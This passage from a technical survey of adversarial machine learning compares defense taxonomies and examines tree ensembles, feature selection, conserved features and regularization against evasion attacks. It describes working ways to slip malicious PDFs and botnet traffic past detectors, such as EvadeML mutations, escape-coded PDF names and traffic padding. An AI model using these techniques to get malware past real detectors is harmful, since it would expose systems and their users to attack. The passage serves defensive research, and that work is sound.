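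The same defense can be "proactive" in one survey and "reactive" in another. Biggio and Roli would call a detector installed before a system's release proactive, because it anticipates future attacks, while Machado and colleagues would call it reactive, because it is a detector. Weekly retraining on reported spam would be reactive for Biggio and Roli but proactive for Machado and colleagues. Miller and colleagues call a defense proactive if its designer had no specific knowledge of the attacker's strategy, and they also use "reactive" for attacks that exploit knowledge of a defense.

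### Where the defense sits

Another group of taxonomies sorts defenses by where they act along an input's path through the system. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* divides them into pre-processing, model hardening and post-processing. Pre-processing covers steps taken before the model runs, including detecting adversarial inputs, reducing the number of features, randomizing inputs and spotting suspicious queries. Model hardening covers changes made while developing or training the model. Post-processing covers adding noise to the model's outputs and, less obviously, distillation and combinations of several defenses.

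Where a defense sits in the pipeline affects its drawbacks and who can install it. Checking or transforming every input slows the running system, whereas adversarial training requires more computation during training and often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. A company that has bought a finished model can put an input filter in front of it but may be unable to retrain it.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) uses a coarser division, between defenses that focus on features and defenses that combine several models. The feature group includes a detector that makes random changes to an input and measures how much the model's outputs vary. The pipeline scheme would call the same detector pre-processing, even though it has to run the model several times before it decides.

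### Tests, proofs and NIST's short list

Defenses also differ in the evidence behind them. An empirical defense is supported by tests in which attacks failed, while a certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction. Tests give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If the best available attacks leave a classifier right on 50 of 100 test inputs, and proofs cover 40 of those 50, its true robust accuracy on the test inputs is between 40% and 50%. Stronger attacks or better proofs can narrow this range.

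A certificate applies only to specific inputs and specific changes to them. Miller and colleagues observe that some training methods guarantee a stable prediction within a region around each training example, but not within a region of the same size around new inputs. Randomized smoothing certifies new inputs one at a time. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on random samples.

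*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey of defenses for communication systems built on learned models, sorts them into preventive defenses (applied before deployment), reactive defenses (operating while the system runs), and certifiable defenses. The categories overlap because the first two are based on timing and the third on evidence. For example, randomized smoothing is certifiable and also operates while the system runs.

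In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have defeated many of the mitigations proposed in recent years. They focus on three classes that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. They list limits for each. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Randomized smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification, which uses mathematical tools to check what a network can output, scales poorly and supports only some operations.

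The three categories do not include detection. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a defense that classifies them correctly. They also ask designers to test new defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

Formal verification is unusual among NIST's three classes of defense because it checks a finished network without changing it. If a defense is defined as a change to the classification system, verification only provides evidence about defenses. An engineer who verifies an adversarially trained network uses two of the three classes on one model.

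*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a paper on attacks against systems that combine images and text, gives a similar short list. It names adversarial training and randomized smoothing as defenses that withstand adaptive evaluation, but describes limits to both. Adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another, and smoothing can typically certify only against changes smaller than those people fail to notice. Both short lists will need revising if a new attack succeeds, which is a drawback for a standard reference. They are still more useful to someone choosing a defense today than a catalogue that gives broken and unbroken methods equal space.

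### Seven defenses compared

Seven defenses are enough to show how these schemes relate. A tree ensemble is a set of decision trees that vote. Feature removal drops features that attackers can easily change. Weight regularization adds a penalty on large weights during training. Distillation trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The other two defenses are a detector and randomized smoothing.

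Where a defense's designers do not state what they assume about the attacker, the table gives the assumption that must be true for the defense to work.

| Defense | Point of intervention | Assumed attacker knowledge | Assumed attacker capability | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | model class | needs the model's gradients and has no surrogate | often unstated | attack tests |
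| Feature removal | features | can be full | cannot change the remaining features | attack tests |
| Weight regularization | training | can be full | changes limited in a norm that matches the penalty | a proof about training for some linear models, and attack tests |
| Distillation | training | relies on the model's own gradients | small changes | attack tests, later overturned |
| Adversarial training | training | can be full | changes of the kind and size used in training | attack tests, including adaptive ones |
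| Detector | input handling | often unaware of the detector | changes that make the input look unusual | attack tests, many later overturned |
| Randomized smoothing | input handling and output | can be full | ℓ2 changes within a certified radius | a probabilistic proof for individual inputs |

Weight regularization is neither clearly empirical nor clearly certified. Biggio and Roli describe a proof that, for one kind of linear classifier, training with a penalty on the weights is equivalent to training against worst-case noise of limited size. The proof shows which attacker the penalty guards against, but it does not certify the prediction for any new input.

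The table is also simplified. Adversarial training includes methods that train against different attacks, and a detector tested against fully informed attackers should have a different entry from one tested only against attackers who did not know about it.

### One defense in several categories

The surveys disagree most about how to classify distillation. Miller and colleagues group it with methods that build robustness into training, and Machado and colleagues put it under gradient masking. Biggio and Roli discuss it as an example of security by obscurity, and it counts as post-processing in the pipeline scheme for network intrusion detection.

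Distillation changes how a model is trained, and its effect is gradient masking, so those two classifications are compatible. Classifying it as post-processing is hard to justify, because the second network finishes training before deployment, even though it learns from the first network's outputs.

"Obscurity" is also an awkward label for distillation. A white-box attacker knows everything in the knowledge tuple but may still find a distilled network's gradients useless. Biggio and Roli mean that masking conceals the direction in which to change an input, which an attacker can recover from a surrogate. Their label therefore describes distillation's effect on one method of attack, although they define the category by what the defender hides from the attacker.

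Machado and colleagues also classify adversarial training as gradient masking. But they call the version that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD the most promising defense in the literature, and say it resists both white-box and black-box attacks. The category therefore includes both the defense they rate highest and one that attackers can defeat using surrogate models, so knowing that a defense belongs to it doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust it.

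The line between detectors and robust classifiers can come down to a single label. Let T be a training set whose images belong to n classes, let x be an image in T with correct class y, and let x' be an adversarial example made from x. Two defenses then enlarge the training set as follows:

Adversarial training: T ∪ {(x', y)}

Detector with an added class: T ∪ {(x', n + 1)}

For both adversarial training and the added-class detector, the designer generates adversarial examples, adds them to the data and retrains the same network. Adversarial training teaches the network to label an altered 3 as a 3, while the detector is trained to label every altered digit "adversarial". Machado and colleagues nevertheless place the two in different categories on both of their axes. Carlini and Wagner's fully informed attacker defeated the added-class detector. Because this detector intervenes in training,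 it would also need a different entry in the table from a separate filter that screens inputs.

Sources also classify randomized smoothing differently. NIST gives it its own class, *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* counts it as certifiable, and *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* calls it "ensemble-inspired". The last description is reasonable because randomized smoothing combines the classifier's answers for noisy copies of an input by voting, much as an ensemble combines its members' answers, but an ordinary ensemble provides no robustness certificate.

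### What a taxonomy should be able to do

A good taxonomy should have a category for every defense, put each defense in only one category, and help a tester decide which attack to try. The published taxonomies vary in how well they meet each of these criteria.

Categories are hard to keep separate when one list mixes different kinds of property. Machado and colleagues list six approaches, including gradient masking, which is an effect, and preprocessing, which is a technique, so a defense can easily be both. They classify a method that randomly resizes and pads each image as preprocessing, but their definition of gradient masking also includes randomized preprocessing. They define ensemble defenses as ones that can choose among several models at run time, but they include a method that trains one classifier on adversarial images made with several other networks.

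Biggio and Roli's taxonomy has a similar problem with ensembles. It lists them under security by design, because several classifiers can combine their decisions in ways that resist evasion, and under security by obscurity, because ensembles are difficult to reverse-engineer. Both reasons may apply to the same ensemble. The table records the two properties separately, so an ensemble doesn't have to be assigned to only one category.

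How many defenses a taxonomy covers depends partly on its purpose. The taxonomies of Barreno and colleagues and of Biggio and Roli can classify measures outside the model, such as limiting feedback. Machado and colleagues concentrate on image classifiers, and their taxonomy has no obvious category for query limits. NIST deliberately leaves most defenses out of its three classes. Schemes that sort defenses by pipeline stage cover the most, because every defense intervenes at some stage.

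That breadth makes the taxonomy weaker on the third standard, because a defense's location alone is little indication of its security. Three changes to the toy spam filter show why. One owner changes the input handling by rounding each feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring. Another trains the filter so that its weights and constant are 100 times larger, and reports the probability of spam as p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the enlarged score. A third changes the output so that the filter returns only "spam" or "legitimate".

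Each change defeats an attacker who follows the gradient of the filter's output. Rounding keeps the score constant between steps. With the larger weights, the message (0.9, 0, 0.4) scores 100, so p is 1 to the computer's precision and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. If the filter outputs only a label, a tiny change to the message does not change the output. When the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the message unchanged.

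However, the spammer can still get a message past all three filters, because none of the owners moved the decision boundary far enough to stop it. The poor surrogate from the discussion of transfer has the right signs, so the spammer can use it to work out that "free" and the exclamation marks should be lowered and "meeting" raised. Moving each feature by 0.3 gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which scores −0.05 on the original filter and −5 on the enlarged one. Rounding leaves these values unchanged, and the label becomes "legitimate".

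Defenses that intervene in the same place can call for different attacks. Weight regularization, distillation and adversarial training all intervene in training. A surrogate model is a natural choice against distillation, but against the other two, a tester would do better to try input changes that differ in shape or size from those the training prepared for. A surrogate with usable gradients also works against tree ensembles, which intervene in the model class, because they, like distilled models, lack usable gradients of their own.

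The two columns on assumptions are a better guide, because the tester can look for attacks that violate each assumption. If feature removal assumes that attackers cannot change the remaining features, the tester should look for a way to change them in a real email or program. If a detector assumes that attackers do not know about it, the tester should optimize against the detector and the classifier together. No such attack works against randomized smoothing inside its certified radius, so the tester has to go outside that radius, either with a larger change or with one that ℓ2 distance measures badly, such as shifting the whole picture a few pixels to one side.

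## Changing the model class or the features

In the toy spam filter, adding "meeting" lowers the score at the same rate in every message, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. A spammer who discovers this can keep using it. A defender can switch to a type of model in which a word's effect varies from message to message, or keep the model and use features that the attacker cannot change in ways that lower the score.

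### Nonlinear detectors for malicious PDFs

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear models in experiments on PDF malware. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and used half for training and half for testing. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then let the attacker add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file.

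The linear detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a model that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples on both sides. The attack that beat it with five to ten added keywords was very simple: it kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in harmless files. A second SVM used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to the training files and so gives a curved boundary. It was somewhat harder to evade. The neural networks held out only until the attack also imitated legitimate files. That version of the attack minimizes

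F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here g(x) is the detector's score, and the sum measures how closely x resembles n legitimate files xᵢ. The function k shrinks with distance, h sets how fast it shrinks, and λ sets the weight given to resemblance. Setting λ = 0 gives the original attack, while λ = 500 gives the attacker a slope to follow even where g is flat. Changing the model class mostly changed which attack worked best. Against the linear detector, the attack with λ = 500 did worse than the original because it took a less direct path to the boundary.

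An attacker without the detector's weights could train a surrogate model on only 100 files labeled by the detector, and use it to evade detection almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge.

A year later two of the paper's co-authors, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, attacked PDFRate, a detector that Smutz and Stavrou had built from a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble. Outsiders knew only 135 of its 202 features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how the attack picked 30 harmless files, added content to the malicious file to make it resemble each of them in turn, and kept the version that did best against the target. This kind of imitation uses no gradient, so it could be used against a forest, which doesn't have one.

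Šrndić and Laskov had also built their own detectors. SL2013 is an RBF SVM that checks a PDF for 6,087 structural paths, chains of references that lead from the file's root to one of its objects. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same meaning and uses 961, partly to make imitation harder. EvadeML, an attack that Xu, Qi and Evans published in 2016, evaded both detectors. It randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, then runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine, to check that it still does harm. It then further modifies the variants that score best. The attacker needs the detector's scores but doesn't need to know how the detector works.

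Hidost, a redesign of SL2013, did not resist EvadeML any better. When Tong and colleagues ran the attack on 100 malicious files, SL2013 still caught 16 of them and Hidost caught 2.

### Trees without gradients

Suppose the spam filter's owner replaces the linear formula with three very small decision trees. The first votes +1 if "free" is above 0.4, the second if "meeting" is below 0.2, and the third if the exclamation marks are above 0.35. Each votes −1 otherwise. The filter adds up the votes and marks the message as spam if the total is positive.

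The message (0.9, 0, 0.4) gets a total of 3. The gradient is zero because a tiny change to any feature flips no vote, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose a change. But the spammer only needs to flip two votes. The smallest changes that do this are raising "meeting" to 0.2 and lowering the exclamation marks to 0.35, which brings the total to −1. The largest change to any feature is 0.2, whereas the linear filter required 0.29.

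Finding the smallest change to an input that flips a tree ensemble's label is easy with three trees but hard with a thousand. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved that even deciding whether any input gets the opposite label is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every ensemble. Their proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a tree, so that an input satisfies the formula if the trees' outputs add up to a positive number. The problem was much easier to solve for the trees that ordinary training produces.

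Their exact attack describes the ensemble as a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. One such variable records the answer to each question in the trees, and another variable for each leaf records whether its tree ends there. The constraints do three jobs:

- They keep the answers consistent, since a value below 0.4 must also be below 0.6.
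- They select exactly one leaf in each tree.
- They force the total to cross zero.

A standard solver then looks for the solutions that change the input least. Kantchelian and colleagues also built a faster, approximate attack that repeatedly changes the one feature that moves the total most.

The attacks targeted models trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, starting from 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The boosted trees, an ensemble of 1,000 in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, had an error rate of 0.25% on unaltered images. The random forest had an error rate of 0.20%, and a neural network and an RBF SVM did about equally well. Yet evading the two tree ensembles took the smallest changes of all the models, under all four norms. They were easier to evade than plain linear models that made six times as many errors on unaltered images.

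Tree ensembles are popular for detecting network intrusions. In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) found a similar weakness in random forests used to detect botnets, groups of hijacked computers, from records of network connections. The simulated attacker knew neither the algorithm nor the features and padded the traffic by making connections last up to two minutes longer or adding up to 1,024 bytes or 100 packets. The average detection rate fell from 97% to 26%.

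### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues then used their fast attack to harden the boosted trees. Before building each new tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to mislead the ensemble built so far. They added these images to the training data with their correct labels, and the next tree learned to correct the ensemble's errors on both the original and altered images. Training used more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds, though never more than 24,000 at a time.

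| | Boosted trees | After adversarial boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of each tree | 4 | 6 |
| Error on unaltered images | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Pixels an attacker must change (ℓ0) | among the fewest of any model | the most of any model |
| Size of change needed in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | small | smaller still |

The errors differ by one image out of 1,990, so hardening did not reduce accuracy or clearly improve it. But it made the trees less robust under the other norms. Adversarial boosting assumes an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, and the hardened trees became more sensitive to an attacker who changes many pixels slightly.

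The hardened trees' losses in robustness under three norms are better established than their gain under ℓ0. The exact solver was still running on these trees after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest evasive change it had found within an hour. A longer search could only find smaller changes, which might reduce the gain in ℓ0 but could not reverse the losses in the other norms.

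### When several models vote

A tree ensemble is one kind of classifier ensemble, a system that combines the answers of several models. The usual hope is that an attacker will have to fool many models at once. Whether that is true depends on how the system combines them. If the three small trees are treated as three separate spam filters, the owner could choose any of these rules:

| The message is spam if | Votes the spammer must flip | Largest change to any feature |
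|---|---|---|
| all three filters say so | 1 | 0.05 |
| at least two say so | 2 | 0.20 |
| any one says so | 3 | 0.50 |

Evading the "free" filter alone requires a change of 0.5. Adding two weaker filters and taking a majority vote reduces that to 0.2, and requiring all three to agree before blocking a message reduces it to 0.05. In both cases, adding models makes the system easier to evade. Blocking a message if any filter flags it preserves the full 0.5, but it also blocks every message that hardly mentions meetings. Better filters would have the same problem to a lesser degree. If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate mail, and never the same messages, together they wrongly flag 3%.

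Averaging the scores of an ensemble's members can work better. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work showing that averaging linear classifiers can make evasion harder. A plausible reason is that an average spreads its weight over more features. Averaging helps less if the members share a weakness, which is likely when they have the same training data and features. An adversarial example made against one member may then fool the others too.

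### Two ensembles for two attackers

*Divided We Fall* describes a mixture of experts, an ensemble in which a small extra network, the router, decides how much each member counts for each input. Its output is

y = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. There are nine experts. One starts with training on unaltered images, four on FGSM examples and four on PGD examples, and then all nine train together with the router. The assumed attacker knows everything, including the router, but can change each pixel only slightly.

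On CIFAR-10, the system classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, and 64% under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A single network trained on PGD examples classified 88% correctly without the attack and 58% under it.

The accuracy figures under PGD are probably too high. Eight networks with no defense still classified 37% to 46% of the images correctly under the same attack, although PGD at this budget normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. The results also fail a check that Carlini and colleagues recommend, that multi-step attacks should outperform single-step ones. The single network that kept 58% accuracy under PGD kept only 41% under FGSM, a single-step attack, even though FGSM had a slightly smaller budget. The PGD attack was therefore weaker than it should have been, and the mixture's true robust accuracy may be well below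 64%.

Accuracy under attack can fall sharply when the attack is strengthened. ADVMoE, another mixture in the same tests, kept 43% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, under 50 steps of PGD but only 8% under 100 steps with three restarts. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered its accuracy by less than two points. ADVMoE's router picks a few experts and ignores the others. Such hard choices can interrupt the gradient, so the weaker attack may have got stuck on SVHN, though nobody tested that explanation.

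*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) presents RESSAP, a defense against attackers who see only the labels a classifier outputs and try to evade it in as few queries as possible. RESSAP trains many weak classifiers, each on its own subset of the features, and answers each query with a randomly chosen few. Its designers measure security by the number of queries an attacker needs and report an improvement on synthetic data.

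RESSAP builds the subsets using a two-part score for each feature. The first part, importance, is how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled among the examples. The second, stability, is how little accuracy changes when small random noise is added to the feature. Stability is a doubtful measure of security, because crafted changes can cause many errors in a model that random noise hardly affects.

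Choosing classifiers at random hinders a label-only attacker, who may get different answers to the same message. The attacker can still send each message ten times to see how often it gets through, but this takes ten times as many queries, which matters if the provider limits or charges for them. An attacker with a stolen copy of the system avoids this problem by testing every weak classifier privately and looking for a message that nearly all of them pass.

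The mixture of experts makes the more demanding assumption about the attacker's knowledge, because a defense that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a label-only attacker who makes the same changes. But its claim covers only small changes to pixels, while RESSAP's threat model allows any valid input, however different from the original. Neither defense's results therefore show that it would withstand the other's attacker.

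### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

The experiments on PDFRate suggest that features can matter more than the model. Tong and colleagues tested two versions of PDFRate, both RBF SVMs with the same 135 features. One version used the features' numeric values, and EvadeML got 98 of 100 files past it. The other used only whether each value was zero, and EvadeML failed on all 100. The change in features stopped an attack that a change in model class had not, although other attacks did better than EvadeML against the second version.

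Designers often discard features to make a classifier faster. Ordinary feature selection keeps those that best separate the classes in unaltered data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this can weaken security. A spam filter that relies on five words can be evaded by changing at most five words. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that more features make a model more fragile, but they measure an attacker's effort by the size of the change to each feature (ℓ∞), which can be smaller when there are more features. Discarding features instead limits how many an attacker has to change (ℓ0), which is the measure spammers usually care about.

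Zhang and colleagues therefore select features for accuracy and security together:

maximize G(θ) + λS(θ), keeping exactly m features

θ lists which features to keep. G is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered data, and S is the average size of the smallest change that gets a malicious sample past it. For word features, S is the number of words an attacker must add or remove. λ sets how much security counts.

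The forward version of the algorithm starts with no features and repeats four steps:

1. Add each unused feature to the current set in turn, and train a classifier on the result.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy, and attack it to find how many changes evasion takes.
3. Keep the feature that gives the highest combined score.
4. Stop when the set has m features.

The backward version starts with every feature and discards one at a time. Both it and the forward version are slow. Choosing 100 words out of 500 with the forward version means comparing 45,050 candidate sets, and training and attacking several classifiers for each. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers can usually do this work before deployment.

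Their spam test used a linear SVM and 500 words from a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They set the filter to block 1% of legitimate mail and let the spammer change up to 20 words. Without an attack, the new method and ordinary feature selection performed about equally. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam at every feature-set size they compared, whether the spammer knew the filter exactly or only had a surrogate. But with 20 changed words, even the spammer with a surrogate could get through almost every time.

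On PDF malware, where the attacker could only add keywords, the results were less consistent. Most of the improvements were statistically significant against an attacker with a surrogate, but few were against a fully informed attacker. The algorithm mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files than in harmless ones, which makes sense because the attacker could not lower their counts.

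### Removing features the attacker can change

The same idea can be taken to its limit by dropping every feature that an attacker could use. Suppose a spammer can add text but cannot delete any. The owner of the toy filter drops "meeting", leaving

g(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₃ − 1

The message (0.9, 0, 0.4) still scores 1.0. Both remaining weights are positive, so it seems the spammer can't lower the score by adding anything, even if they know the whole formula.

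But the two features measure how densely "free" and the exclamation marks occur. If the spammer doubles the length of the message with neutral text, both values halve, giving (0.45, 0, 0.2) and a score of zero. A little more text gets the message delivered. The owner correctly assumed that the spammer could not delete anything, but wrongly concluded that the feature values could not fall. Counting occurrences instead of measuring density would have prevented this evasion.

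Removing the "meeting" feature also makes the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. A colleague's message asking whether you are free for a meeting might have features (0.6, 0.5, 0). The original filter scores it −0.3 and lets it through. Without the "meeting" feature, the filter scores it 0.2 and sends it to the spam folder.

Apruzzese and colleagues measured how removing features affected their botnet detectors. They removed four features that an attacker could pad: connection duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. With no attack, the share of botnet traffic that the detectors caught fell from 97% to 90%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 98% to 85%. For every 1,000 malicious connections, the detectors would raise about 160 false alarms instead of about 22. The researchers consider this unacceptable, which is understandable for a network where harmless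 connections vastly outnumber malicious ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues did not test the reduced detectors under attack, so the experiment shows the harm from removing features but not the benefit. The benefit may have been smaller than expected, because they list only the four features as removed, and padding the traffic would also change others in the original set: total bytes, bytes per second, bytes per packet, packets per second and the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes.

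### Features the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues focused on what they call conserved features. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would stop the attacker's malware from working. A PDF that attacks through JavaScript, for example, needs an object that contains the script and usually another that launches it.

The procedure finds conserved features by experiment. For each malicious file, it deletes one object at a time and runs the result in a sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the attacker could do without that object, and its feature is not conserved. If the malicious behavior stops, the procedure replaces the object with a harmless one and runs the file again. A feature counts as conserved for that file only if both deletion and replacement disable the malware.

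Different files depend on different objects, so the last step combines the results. It drops a feature if the files that don't need it outnumber those that do by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, 7 out of 961 for Hidost, and 4 out of 135 for the yes/no version of PDFRate.

Statistics alone would not have identified the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all 8 conserved ones. Some conserved features, such as the entry that lists a document's pages, are also common in harmless files. Conversely, a feature may be a strong sign of malware only because attackers don't bother to change it. For example, many leave the author field blank, but they could easily fill it in.

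For the same reason, conserved features alone make a poor classifier. A classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time. But when Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware.

The conserved features proved more useful as a limit on simulated attacks. Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked each detector, added the successful evasions to its training data and retrained it. If they simulated the attack on the features alone, the simulated attacker could, for example, delete the JavaScript, and retraining would teach the detector to flag a harmless document. They therefore repeated the simulation without allowing changes to the conserved features. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

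| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature changes | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

Retraining on EvadeML itself did about as well, but the benefit did not carry over to other attacks. Most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML failed to stop any attempts by MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, while those retrained with conserved features held fixed stopped them all.

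The results depend on which features are fixed, and intuition is not a reliable way to choose them. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 improved to 100% but Hidost reached only 53%.

### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

A defense based on conserved features does not depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows which features they are still needs them. But the defender must be right about which edits are possible, and the tests with EvadeML were a lenient check of that. The procedure for finding conserved features deletes and replaces objects and checks the result in a sandbox. EvadeML makes the same kinds of edit and uses the same sandbox, so it was unlikely to find a change that the procedure had missed.

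Tong and colleagues then wrote a different kind of attack, which changes how names in the PDF are written. The format allows any character in a name to be written as a numeric code, so "/JS" can also appear as "/#4a#53". A PDF reader treats the two as the same, but the program that extracted PDFRate's features did not. The malicious script still worked, but the features that were supposed to reveal it dropped to zero, so the classifier that used only conserved features caught none of the malicious files. The detector retrained with the conserved features fixed still caught 98%, because it also used the other 131 features.

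An earlier attack, reverse mimicry, inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. A considerable share of its files evaded the conserved-feature versions of SL2013 and Hidost because the script was at a path that neither detector checks. Here, too, the malware kept everything it needed to work, but the defender's chosen features did not capture it.

Taken far enough, such attacks leave a learning algorithm nothing to work with. Suppose the attacker produces a malicious file z' whose features exactly match those of a harmless file b, so that φ(z') = φ(b). A classifier f sees only the features, and therefore

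f(φ(z')) = f(φ(b))

If a malicious file z' and a benign file b have the same feature values, a classifier must block both or pass both. This is true of a linear model, a decision forest and a mixture of nine neural networks, and more training data would not help. A detector that rejects unusual inputs would not help either, because z' is as ordinary as b on the features it measures. The defender has to measure something else, for example by decoding the names in a PDF before counting them, or by opening the file in a sandbox and recording what it does.

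## Regularization as protection against a bounded attacker

As long as a malicious file's features differ from those of harmless files, evasion depends on how sharply the classifier's score responds to each change, and training can control that. The usual tool is regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimizes. For a linear SVM, that quantity is

R(w) + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

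The score is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The example's margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive if the classifier gets the example right. The sum is the hinge loss, to which an example contributes only if its margin is below 1. R is the penalty, and C sets how much the hinge loss matters relative to R.

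Designers mostly use penalties on large weights to prevent overfitting. Without a penalty, a filter may give a huge weight to a rare word that happens to occur in two training messages, both spam. The penalty also limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change.

### How far a bounded change can lower the margin

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the input, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm. The margin becomes

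y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

Only the last term depends on the attacker, who tries to minimize it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's best move is to shift every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, as FGSM does. Each feature then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, so the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the margin falls by ε‖w‖∞. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves straight toward the boundary, and the margin falls by ε‖w‖₂.

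In general, the lowest margin the attacker can reach is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. The toy spam filter's weights, (2, −1, 0.5), have dual norms of 3.5, 2.29 and 2 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Dividing the message's score of 1.0 by these gives the same smallest changes as before: 0.29, 0.44 and 0.50.

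Shrinking the weights alone does not protect the filter. If its owner divides the weights and the constant by ten, the attacker's effect on the score falls to a tenth, but so does the score, and the same change still evades the filter. The hinge loss counters this by penalizing margins below 1. Together, the hinge loss and the regularization term favor a classifier whose margins are large compared with the dual norm of its weights.

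### When a penalty is equivalent to an attacker

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the exact equivalence that Biggio and Roli cite. Imagine that an adversary may disturb the m training examples by δ₁, …, δₘ, and that training minimizes the hinge loss under the worst disturbance:

minimize over w and b: max Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)), subject to Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c

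This problem has the same solutions as ordinary regularized training:

minimize over w and b: c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The theorem requires the hinge loss, training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, and a budget c that applies to the total disturbance across all the examples.

The proof compares the two quantities for any fixed w and b. Because the data is not separable, the classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example already has a positive hinge loss, so using the whole budget on it raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖*. No other use of the budget raises the loss more, since each example's loss rises by at most its share of the budget times ‖w‖*, and the shares add up to c. If the data is separable, the penalty is still an upper bound on the damage, but the attacker may not be able to reach it.

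A total budget restricts the adversary much more than a budget of the same size for each example. With a total of 10 for 1,000 messages, the adversary could change one message by 10 or every message by 0.01. If each message had its own budget of 10, the total could reach 10,000, and the matching penalty could be up to 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues consider a per-example budget overly conservative because it allows the worst disturbance to every example at once.

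For noisy data that is a fair objection, but a spammer can rewrite every message and does not have less budget for the second because of the first. A per-example budget fits evasion better. It puts the term ε‖w‖* inside each hinge loss, where it costs nothing for examples with enough margin to spare:

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖*)

Unlike a spammer, the adversary in the proof also makes all its changes to an example that the classifier already gets wrong, which raises the loss without causing a new error. The theorem therefore identifies the norm that a penalty controls, but the filter's owner cannot use the coefficient c to determine how much rewriting of each message the filter can withstand.

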